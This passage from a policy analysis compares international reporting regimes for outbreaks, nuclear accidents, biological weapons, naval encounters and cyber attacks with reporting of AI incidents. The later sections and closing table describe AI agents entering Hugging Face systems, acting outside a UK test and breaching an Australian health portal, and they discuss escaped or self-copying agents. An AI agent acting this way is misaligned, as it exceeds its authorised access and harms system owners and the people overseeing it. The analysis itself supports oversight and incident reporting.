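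A state may go further than the WHO recommends, but under the Regulations its measures may not restrict travel more than a reasonably available alternative that would protect people equally well. A needless travel ban can therefore break the Regulations even though the advice against it isn't binding. In practice this makes little difference, because nobody penalises the state. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, called the lack of clear consequences a weakness of the Regulations and quoted the WHO's view that the best incentives are peer pressure and public knowledge.

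A government decides whether to notify the WHO in three steps:

1. It checks whether the disease is smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome). It must always report these four, even if there is only one case.
2. For anything else, it asks whether the event has a serious impact on public health, is unusual or unexpected, carries a significant risk of international spread, and carries a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. Some diseases, including cholera and Ebola, must always go through these questions.
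3. If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, it notifies the WHO.

Under the last of the four questions, a state has a stronger legal duty to report an outbreak if it expects other countries to punish it for the outbreak.

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) also set several deadlines.

| Who must act | What they must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| National health authority | Assess an urgent report from a local clinic or laboratory | 48 hours |
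| Affected state | Notify the WHO of an event that qualifies | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Any state | Tell the WHO about cases crossing a border that point to a risk abroad | 24 hours |
| State that the WHO asks about a rumour | Give a first reply | 24 hours |
| State that turns travellers away | Tell the WHO and give its health reasons | 48 hours |

The 24-hour notification period starts when officials finish assessing an outbreak, so a government that assesses slowly, or never looks for outbreaks, can report late without missing the deadline. Politicians may also be involved. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the officials who deal with the WHO first seek sign-off from the health ministry, although they may discuss a strongly suspected case with the WHO before the laboratory confirms it.

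The WHO may use reports from doctors, journalists and disease-monitoring websites without waiting for an official notice, and it asks the state concerned to verify them. If the state refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments. In the reporting game between two states, these powers raise *q*, the chance that others discover what a state has hidden.

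### Whether affected states report in time

The old International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia that appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. Chinese officials gave the WHO its first figures in February 2003, after rumours had already spread abroad. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. The government then raised its count for the city from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. SARS reached more than two dozen countries, killed 774 people and prompted governments to finish revising the Regulations.

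Reporting has become faster since the 1990s. In 2010 Emily Chan and colleagues found that, for outbreaks the WHO had verified, the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. The new Regulations can only partly explain this drop, because they applied for just the last two years of that period and the internet was also spreading.

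The 2009 influenza pandemic went fairly well in this respect. Mexico and the United States told the WHO about their first unusual cases in April, and the WHO declared an emergency on 25 April. Mexico had sent samples to a Canadian laboratory, which identified the new virus, so Mexico could hardly have kept the discovery secret for long.

Ebola spread in West Africa for about three months before anyone identified it. A two-year-old boy in a Guinean village fell ill in December 2013, and the authorities declared an outbreak the following March. The main reason for the delay was weak capacity to detect and investigate outbreaks. The International Health Regulations require states to have this capacity, but only 42 of 196 reported meeting the requirement by the first deadline in 2012, and 64 by 2014, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action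 Plan*. The WHO then waited until August to declare an emergency, longer than Guinea had taken to identify the outbreak.

COVID-19 is the strongest evidence that the new rules did not end concealment. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website and a post on a disease-monitoring service. It asked Beijing for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit. Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome some days before a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January without official permission. The authorities closed that team's laboratory the next day. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

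But the facts came out within weeks, partly because China could not control every laboratory. Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan on 13 January. The comparable delay with SARS had been months.

The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) was another failure of detection. The WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness in the north-eastern province of Ituri that had killed four health workers in four days, according to its *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). The DRC declared an outbreak on 15 May, as soon as its national laboratory had confirmed the cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that genetic sequencing put the start of the outbreak in February, and that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid.

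Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus, caused the outbreak. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) points out that the most widely available tests in the DRC do not reliably detect it, and that health workers had to send samples from a conflict zone to the capital. Critics also blamed cuts in American aid for weakening surveillance, and some thought the WHO should have published the alert of 5 May sooner. The WHO had waited for laboratory results, which avoided the risk of a false alarm but gave neighbouring countries ten days less warning.

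After the announcement, the DRC reported daily figures but could not carry out much of the experts' advice. Health workers were supposed to check on everyone who had been in contact with a patient, but on 21 May they were reaching only 21% of these contacts because of insecurity and restrictions on movement (WHO, 2026). By 17 November the outbreak had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

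Most of these delays fit Chayes and Chayes's argument that states usually break reporting rules because they lack capacity. The exceptions, SARS and COVID-19, both involved a powerful government that controlled its press and had a lot to lose. The sample is biased, since it would not include an outbreak that a government hid until it died out.

Reporting is easiest when no government has much to lose. In May 2026 Britain told the WHO about a cluster of severe illness on a Dutch-flagged cruise ship, later identified as hantavirus, a lung infection that people usually catch from rodents. Passengers had already left the ship at Saint Helena, so health authorities in several countries had to trace them. The Katy News' *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026) describes investigations with Argentina and Chile into where the first patient caught it. Argentina took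 part even though its government had announced the year before that it would leave the WHO. WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026) records 13 cases and three deaths by the end of the outbreak. This is close to what Downs and colleagues would expect, because Britain had almost nothing to lose by reporting.

### Whether other states follow the advice

States have a worse record of following the WHO's advice against restricting travel and trade. During the 2009 pandemic, some governments quarantined healthy Mexican travellers, and others banned pork imports, although people do not catch influenza from eating pork. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop found that about a quarter of states imposed barriers beyond those the WHO advised.

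Rhymer and Speare found that a larger share of states exceeded or disregarded the World Health Organization's travel recommendations during the West African Ebola outbreak: 58 of the 187 with usable information, or 31%. Of these, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, such as quarantine. The researchers searched official websites, travel sites and news reports in March and April 2015, and wrote to embassies where these were unclear. About a third of the entries came from something other than an official website. The search took place months after the emergency began, so the count misses any bans that governments had already lifted.

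Some of the restrictions were of doubtful use. Afghanistan, for example, required a medical certificate showing that a visitor did not have Ebola, but an infected person can test negative until the third day of symptoms, which can take three weeks to appear.

Worsnop argues that governments impose barriers for political cover, because closing a border lets ministers show frightened voters that they are doing something. This pressure should be strongest in democracies with weak health systems, where voters have reason to doubt that hospitals would cope. She found that these countries were more likely than others to impose barriers in 2009 and did so sooner.

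The figures for 2014 only partly fit this. Rhymer and Speare compared regions and income groups but did not test political explanations. One of 53 European states banned entry, compared with 18 of the 44 African states with data and 15 of 35 states in the Americas. Most of those 15 were small countries in or around the Caribbean, where a single case could overwhelm a small island's hospital. But ten high-income countries also banned entry, including Australia and Canada, which have strong health systems. Low-income countries banned entry less often than lower-middle-income ones.

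During COVID-19, states varied much less in whether they restricted travel. The WHO advised against travel restrictions when it declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, and the United States announced a ban on most foreign travellers from China the next day. By late April, every destination that the UN's tourism agency monitored had introduced restrictions.

A government could reasonably restrict travel against expert advice to delay the arrival of cases, so doing so is not always selfish. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that China's closure of Wuhan reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February 2020. In their model, however, even severe limits on travel to and from China did little to slow the epidemic unless people also reduced transmission at home. Advice that forbids a measure altogether loses credibility if the measure sometimes helps,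 and ministers may then take later advice less seriously.

When WHO declared the new emergency on 17 May, it nevertheless advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel or trade, because such measures "have no basis in science" and push people towards unmonitored crossings (*Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). The case against such restrictions is stronger for Ebola than for COVID-19, since people with Ebola are not usually infectious before they have symptoms.

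The United States banned foreign travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan the next day, according to CDC's *Order* (2026), and later renewed the ban several times. Jordan and Bahrain announced bans on 19 May, and Canada followed a week later. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reports that the European Union refused to join them, even after Washington urged European governments to do so before the football World Cup. *Screening and monitoring of travellers returning from countries affected by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) found that European countries mostly monitored people according to their exposure and did not routinely screen travellers at the border. European countries hardly used bans in 2014 either, so the WHO may only have recommended what their governments already preferred.

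### What honest reporting cost South Africa and Uganda

In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana noticed a coronavirus variant with unusually many mutations. South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. Within hours, Britain said it would stop flights from six southern African countries. The WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November and urged governments not to rush into travel bans, but the United States, the European Union and many others imposed them anyway.

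South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its advanced genetic sequencing. Tour operators reported that customers cancelled about a billion rand of bookings within days, at the start of the summer season. The suspended flights also delayed the chemicals that South African laboratories needed to track the variant, which threatened the work that had produced the warning.

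The travel restrictions on southern Africa probably did little to contain Omicron. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. Britain lifted its restrictions on the region in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, by which time Omicron was spreading quickly in both countries.

South Africa's early report of Omicron gave other countries more time to test vaccines and prepare hospitals, but South Africa lost part of its tourist season to the travel bans that followed. Its scientists kept reporting. They had little to gain by silence, because another country would probably have found Omicron within days, and South Africa might then have faced both the bans and an accusation of concealment. A less confident government, or one without independent universities, might have concluded that it was better not to report.

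Uganda had a similar but longer experience in 2026. It confirmed its first case of Bundibugyo virus on 15 May, in a patient from the DRC, and eventually had 20 cases, 15 of them imported, and two deaths. In Kampala in June, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said Uganda was reporting transparently and that other countries' travel restrictions were hurting its economy without doing much to stop the disease, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Uganda had itself suspended travel with the DRC. KLM cancelled flights to Entebbe because some countries' rules also applied to its crews.

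On 27 August, after 42 days without a new case, the WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, welcomed the end of Uganda's outbreak, but several countries kept their restrictions. Daily Monitor's *Ebola* (2026) reports that the American ban was still in place in October, despite appeals from both agencies. The United Arab Emirates partly eased its rules in November. Qatar lifted its restrictions later that month, and Africa CDC gave Uganda's diplomats some of the credit. The Rio Times' *Canada Keeps Ebola Visa Curbs on Uganda* (2026) reports that Canada has frozen visas for people living in Uganda until 25 February 2027, six months after the outbreak ended, while describing the risk to Canada as low.

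In the model of what a company loses by reporting a failure, *F* is the loss that follows the news and *H* is the trust a report earns. The WHO is trying to reduce *F*. It can offer praise, which is part of *H*. Uganda received plenty of praise, but the WHO had no influence over visa decisions.

Restrictions may still discourage reporting less than one might expect. The American and Canadian bans also covered South Sudan, although the WHO's May recommendations listed only the DRC and Uganda as having detected the virus. A country gains less by not reporting an outbreak if its location will get it banned anyway. Nobody has good evidence on how many governments have delayed reports to avoid bans, since those that did have reason to hide it.

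### Changes to the rules since 2024

After COVID-19, governments amended the Regulations and negotiated a separate Pandemic Agreement. The WHO's members adopted the amendments in June 2024, creating a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of states to help carry out the Regulations. The text published by the Council of the EU keeps the 24-hour limit for notification, and no penalties were added. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them.

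The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025, arguing that they would give the WHO too much influence over American policy. Italy and Israel also rejected them. A state that rejects the amendments keeps its obligations under the earlier text, so the rejections did not end these states' duty to report.

The American withdrawal from the WHO was more serious. President Trump ordered it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Because the Regulations bind WHO members, it is now unclear whether the United States has a legal duty to report an outbreak on its own territory. The United States still cooperates at times, but it now decides case by case, which makes its actions harder for other governments to predict. Think Global Health found that it acknowledged the 2026 Ebola outbreak quickly and pledged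 money and supplies.

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It is meant to be legally binding, but countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products developed from them. They missed a May 2026 deadline for the annex, and the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

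The dispute is about what a country should get for sharing. Under the annex, states would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that used them would share some of the resulting vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Poorer countries object that they could not trace who had used their data and would have no guarantee of receiving the vaccines. Indonesia made the same complaint in 2007, when it stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO because it expected it could not afford the vaccines made from them. Some governments therefore want a definite return for information, even about a disease that could kill their own citizens.

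### What carries over to AI

A virus is much harder to hide than an AI incident. Anyone with a sample and a laboratory can sequence its genome, and infected people carry it with them when they travel, which is how laboratories in Canada, Thailand and the Netherlands found viruses that had first caused alarm elsewhere. The evidence of an AI incident is mostly in the developer's private logs, and the victim may not notice anything, as happened in Australia.

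A power to act on unofficial reports would therefore achieve less for AI than it does for the WHO, unless employees could speak freely and outside experts could inspect logs. The 24-hour limit for answering questions would still be useful. A government that suspected an American or Chinese AI agent was involved in an incident could ask an expert body to question the country concerned, and a refusal to answer would at least be on record. A short list of events that states must always report would also work well for AI, because states could rarely dispute whether a case qualifies.

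An expert body for AI would have to give other states different advice from the WHO's. The WHO can usually tell governments to leave their borders open, but a hospital that learns that an AI agent can break into its records should block that agent at once. The expert body could advise on how narrow a restriction should be and when it should end. It might recommend blocking one version of a model until independent testers have confirmed a fix, and leaving the developer's other products alone. Uganda's experience suggests that not all governments would lift restrictions when the experts said it was safe, so a restriction that expired automatically would protect an honest developer better than one that officials had to lift.

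Restrictions after an AI incident would also hurt different parties. A travel ban hurts a whole country, often a fairly poor one, whose government decided to report the outbreak. If other countries restricted a model after an incident, the developer would lose the most, and its customers might find it hard to do without the product. A dominant developer therefore has less to fear from reporting than Uganda had, but a small developer whose customers could switch within a week might lose its business over a single report.

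## Whether rivals warn each other: nuclear, biological, military and cyber arrangements

A government that reports an outbreak under the International Health Regulations mostly risks losing trade and tourism. Telling a rival about a nuclear accident, a biological laboratory or a breached network may also expose a military weakness, so governments have more reason to stay silent. Rivals have still promised for decades to share some of this information. They have kept some of these promises much better than others, and whether a promise was legally binding explains only part of the difference.

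### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The staff first suspected their own reactor, but readings elsewhere in Sweden and the direction of the wind pointed to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident, but that evening the state news agency announced the accident in a few sentences.

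The Soviet government ended its silence within three days because of Sweden's discovery, but it still was not candid. Kyiv's May Day parade went ahead, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May. In August, Soviet scientists gave the IAEA a long technical account in which they mainly blamed the plant's operators. In 1992, the agency's safety advisers shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design after learning facts that the Soviet account had left out. For example, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, a warning sign that radiation monitors abroad could not have detected.

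In 1985 the IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents of this kind, but the Soviet government did not follow them. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a binding treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. A state must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected if an accident at a reactor, fuel plant or similar site could send a significant amount of radiation across a border. Reporting other nuclear accidents, such as those involving weapons, is voluntary, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

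The first notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The state then supplies whatever further details it has, including the "assumed or established" cause, so an unfinished investigation doesn't excuse silence. The treaty contains no penalties, and the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether the radiation matters to other states.

In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced a voluntary severity scale that supplements the treaty. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each step is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Countries rate their own accidents, often before they know much about them. Japan rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 after a month. The scale helps the public compare accidents, but only once someone has acknowledged them.

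In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. No country had reported an accident. The IAEA's emergency centre formally asked the European monitoring networks for their measurements, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. Olivier Masson of France's radiation protection institute then led a study of more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Romania's readings were especially useful because dozens of its stations measured the air several times a day, while most other European sites measured it weekly. They showed a short plume crossing the country from east to west in about four days, according to Physics Today's *Widespread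 radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*.

Masson's team concluded in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019) that the ruthenium came from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly the Mayak complex, and ruled out a crashed satellite and a source in Romania. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) found in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* that the isotopes caught in air filters were consistent with civilian nuclear activity. Russia's weather service had confirmed high levels near Mayak in November 2017, but the state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that its plants were responsible. Nuclear Engineering International noted that no Russian facility had reported an incident by the time Masson's study came out.

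Outside detection established roughly where and when the release happened, and let European authorities tell the public that the levels were harmless. It did not show what went wrong, which other reprocessing plants would need to know to avoid the same accident. Russia could also argue that the treaty did not apply because so little radiation had reached other countries.

In the reporting game between two states, a high chance of discovery deters concealment only because the partner withholds something in response. The ruthenium was almost certain to be discovered once it had spread across a continent with many radiation monitors, but other governments do not seem to have penalized Russia for its silence.

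### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 189 parties. It has no inspectors, and its support unit has a staff of four. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange annual reports to reduce suspicion. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the reports are due by 15 April and cover research laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

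The treaty is binding, but the status of the reports is less clear. Members originally called them "politically binding". For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, mostly from national delegations, who still disagreed about whether the phrase meant that the reports were required or only encouraged.

Until 2021, no more than half the members filed in any year. The total first passed 100 in 2023, when Shearer and colleagues counted 104 reports and CBW Events (2025) counted 106. It reached a record 113 in 2024, about 60% of the members, and 108 had already filed by 12 September 2025. Daniel Feakes, the support unit's chief, gave members other figures in August 2025, according to a United Nations (2025) transcript.

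| Measure of participation | 2020 | 2025, by mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| Filed by the April deadline | 39 | 67 |
| Filed for the first time | 1 | 9 |
| Had never filed | 62 | 35 |

Nobody penalised the states that didn't file. The support unit instead offered training, which had reached people from 145 member states since 2022. The timing fits Chayes and Chayes's argument that many states fail to report because they lack the capacity. Officials also told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information helped them understand their own country's laboratories and rules. A government that had to report on AI incidents every year might similarly discover that it had no reliable way to hear about them from its own developers.

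Many states submit reports, but the convention has no formal procedure for checking their accuracy. The experts Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything others could not already find out. Some errors are unintentional, because countries differ on what counts as defence research. Few officials would notice omissions or errors, since in a survey of about 60 national contact points, 59% never or hardly ever looked at other countries' reports and only 7% did so regularly. About two-thirds of the 2025 reports are closed to the public, so independent researchers can't check them either.

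The Soviet Union is the clearest case of concealment. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. From 1987 it filed yearly reports that left out its large biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russia admitted to it in its report for 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The US State Department says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies, and the yearly reports are not enough to establish who is right.

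The members have been negotiating improvements to the convention since 2023. In August 2026 the chair calculated that they had agreed on 90.6% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But they were still arguing about changes to the reports, including a Russian proposal to cover military laboratories abroad. Every member has to accept the final text, so one government can delay improvements to the report form.

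### Incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships often harassed each other in the 1960s, and some collided. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, an executive agreement that binds both governments but provides no penalties. It requires crews to keep a safe distance and not to simulate attacks. Under the agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, sends information about incidents through naval attachés, and meets the other every year to review what happened.

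Concealment was seldom a problem because the crews on both sides usually saw the incident. They could still disagree about who had caused it, and the yearly review let naval officers settle this among themselves. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the review survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy accused Soviet forces of harassing the USS *Harlan County* and considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser objected that the review was the proper place to complain, and that a delay might let the Soviet side claim that the United States had broken the agreement. The American delegation went, but declined the lavish social programme. Washington did delay the 1985 review by six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

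The reviews also changed how the navies behaved. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that Soviet crews had stopped some kinds of harassment after American complaints, and that the United States had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers. Keeping the reviews secret helped. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler recalls that the Navy had a stamp restricting documents to American and Soviet readers. At one review, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the agreement and said the pilot would be punished, which he probably would not have said in public.

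The agreement had limits. According to a book review by the Naval Historical Foundation (2018), Winkler lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between American forces and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* argues that both governments cared most about their own strategic and tactical aims, and that the agreement did not ease tension between them. But an arrangement between rivals can be useful without improving their relations. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were much rarer than in the 1960s, although nobody knows how far relations would have improved without the agreement. The two navies still held their review in Moscow in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy (2018), four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

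### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have copied much of this arrangement. They agreed on yearly maritime safety talks in 1998, a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, and rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. Yet Beijing has repeatedly failed to answer in a crisis, both before and after it had a special line:

- After American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton until 14 May.
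- When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided on 1 April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials.
- In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, senior Chinese officers did not return calls from the Pentagon, as Politico reported. On 5 August Beijing also cancelled the maritime safety talks.
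- On 4 February 2023, after shooting down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence chiefs. Beijing refused.

In the last case, the telephone worked, but the Chinese government chose not to talk. Its defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

Winkler suggests reasons why the Soviet arrangement lasted longer than those with China. It was an agreement between governments, while those with China are between defence ministries, so China's leaders can more easily order the military to break off contact. Each side now tends to publicise the other's bad behaviour, which makes an admission less likely. American officers also suspect that Beijing wants encounters to feel dangerous so that US forces will leave. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* adds that Washington and Moscow both wanted free access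 to the oceans, while Washington and Beijing disagree about the law of the sea. A Chinese officer who helps American patrols operate safely may seem to accept their right to be there.

Military contacts resumed after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, and the maritime safety talks followed in April 2024. The US-China AI channel announced in September 2026 may depend more on regular meetings that continue during a quarrel than on its equipment. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" between the two capitals. AI safety may be an easier subject than naval patrols, because answering a call about a runaway AI agent does not concede a territorial claim.

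### Cyber security

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure, attack each other's emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. They should also report software vulnerabilities responsibly and share remedies. None of the norms requires a government to tell a victim about an attack. Victims, security companies and intelligence agencies usually uncover attacks by analysing the malicious software and the servers it used. This can take months, and the accused rarely accept the findings.

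On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. In February 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks to prepare for possible sabotage. Russia and China denied the accusations. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States was placing code in Russia's power grid. Hiding code for later use does not clearly break a norm against causing damage, so a government can do it and still say it supports the norms.

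States have also tried to make it easier to reach each other during a cyber incident. In May 2024, the UN opened a directory in which more than 100 governments have listed diplomats or technical staff as contacts. Listing is voluntary, and the UN sends test messages to check that the contacts respond. In July 2025, governments agreed to replace the UN's temporary working group on cyber security with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, from 2026. The forum decides by consensus and cannot impose penalties.

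A contact is most useful when neither government wanted the incident, for example because criminals were responsible, and much less useful when the official who answers works for the attacker. Washington and Moscow set up a line for cyber incidents in 2013, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. There is no public record of either side using it to admit responsibility for an incident. A directory of such contacts may work better for AI control incidents than for most state hacking, because by definition nobody directed the incident and the developer's government can offer an innocent explanation.

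### Four conditions for a warning

The arrangements differ in whether outsiders can detect an incident, whether it endangers both sides, whether a state can disclose it with little harm to itself, and whether specialists meet routinely.

| Case | Outside detection | Shared danger | Low cost of disclosure | Routine contact | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Good for large releases | Yes, for neighbours | No, for serious accidents | Yes, through the IAEA | Large accidents become known, but the cause may not |
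| Biological reports | Poor | Partly | Only for harmless activities | Limited | More reports, little checking |
| US-Soviet incidents at sea | Very good | Yes | Fairly low, in private | Yes, every year | Lasted through several crises |
| US-China military lines | Very good | Partly | No | Often interrupted | Unanswered calls |
| UN cyber norms | Slow and disputed | Usually not | No | Recent | Attacks continued |
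| AI incidents | Poor | Partly | Only for some incidents | Limited between rivals | |

Five cases are too few to measure how much each condition matters. The two naval cases are the most informative pair, because the encounters were similar and both sides could see them. They differed in how politically damaging it was to talk and how regularly the two sides met. Detecting the encounters was therefore not enough to produce cooperation at sea, just as detecting the ruthenium was not enough to get an explanation for it. Concealed weapons programmes suggest that routine paperwork isn't enough either when outsiders can't check it.

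AI incidents do not fully meet any of the four conditions. They fall furthest short on detection by outsiders, as the unnoticed breach of Australia's health portal showed. Victims could make detection easier by keeping better records. Romania could time the ruthenium plume because it took frequent measurements, and network operators in several countries could similarly trace an agent's path by comparing detailed logs. The operators would still miss an incident that never left the developer's own systems.

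Rival states share some of the danger from AI incidents. A flaw in a widely used model puts customers in many countries at risk, and an agent that copies itself could spread back to the country where it started. But an agent that breaks into one foreign database mainly harms the database's owner. If the agent also gives its developer's government useful intelligence, that government and the owner's country have opposite interests.

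The disadvantage of disclosing an incident varies too much for a single answer. It may be small for a harmless failure in a public product, but a government could lose a military lead by reporting that a secret model had escaped.

Routine contact is the easiest condition to change. American and Chinese specialists already talk unofficially. Officials could meet on a fixed schedule to review minor incidents in private, as the two navies did, though these meetings would not show either side what happens in the other's laboratories.

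### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many writers doubt that nuclear history offers many lessons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons and collects the main objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI research, which moves quickly and unpredictably, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

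The first objection weakens proposals to control AI as a whole more than it does a duty to report accidents. Governments could agree to report AI agents that break into foreign systems even if they have not decided who may use AI in medicine or advertising. The early notification treaty likewise covers accidents at nuclear power plants and similar sites, and leaves disputes over nuclear weapons to other agreements.

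The objection about detection is much more serious. Mauricio Baker, one of the writers Hatz reviews, argued in 2023 that governments might be able to verify AI treaties by monitoring the chips developers use. Chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, although they are harder to detect than radioactive material. By monitoring them, a government might learn who can train a large model, but not whether an agent escaped from a test last week. For incident reports, the closest equivalent to Europe's air filters would be records from the networks an agent passes through, but no comparable international system collects them.

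Private ownership also means that a company has to report an AI incident to its government before the government can warn other states. The Soviet state ran Chernobyl, so it could not plausibly blame a company for withholding information. A treaty on AI incidents would work only if each government also had a domestic reporting law. The speed of AI research is a reason to write general rules and update the technical definitions separately. The nuclear treaty's broad description of a dangerous release has lasted for 40 years, but an agreed list of dangerous AI capabilities might be obsolete within two years.

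Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. Finding out why a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI is informative, and nuclear history also supplies concepts and examples of ambitious proposals. This is a fair defence of studying the comparison, but it gives no reason to expect an AI version of the IAEA to work.

Governments adopted the notification treaty only five months after Chernobyl but 41 years after Hiroshima, the shock that critics contrast with the lack of agreement about AI's dangers. They moved quickly partly because the IAEA's 1985 guidelines gave negotiators a text to work from, even though the guidelines had not led Moscow to warn other countries. Guidance on AI incidents that governments ignore today could likewise become the draft of a treaty after a serious accident, if somebody keeps it up to date.

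## Whether developers and governments reported the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents that came to light in 2026 did far less damage than Chernobyl, but as with Chernobyl, most of the people affected depended on someone else to tell them what had happened. The table gives the main dates.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
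| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | 20 July | Unclear | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| UK AI Security Institute's agents act outside a test | July | The institute, before 4 August | Before publication | The institute is part of the government | 4 August |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim was a government agency) | The prime minister, 24 September |
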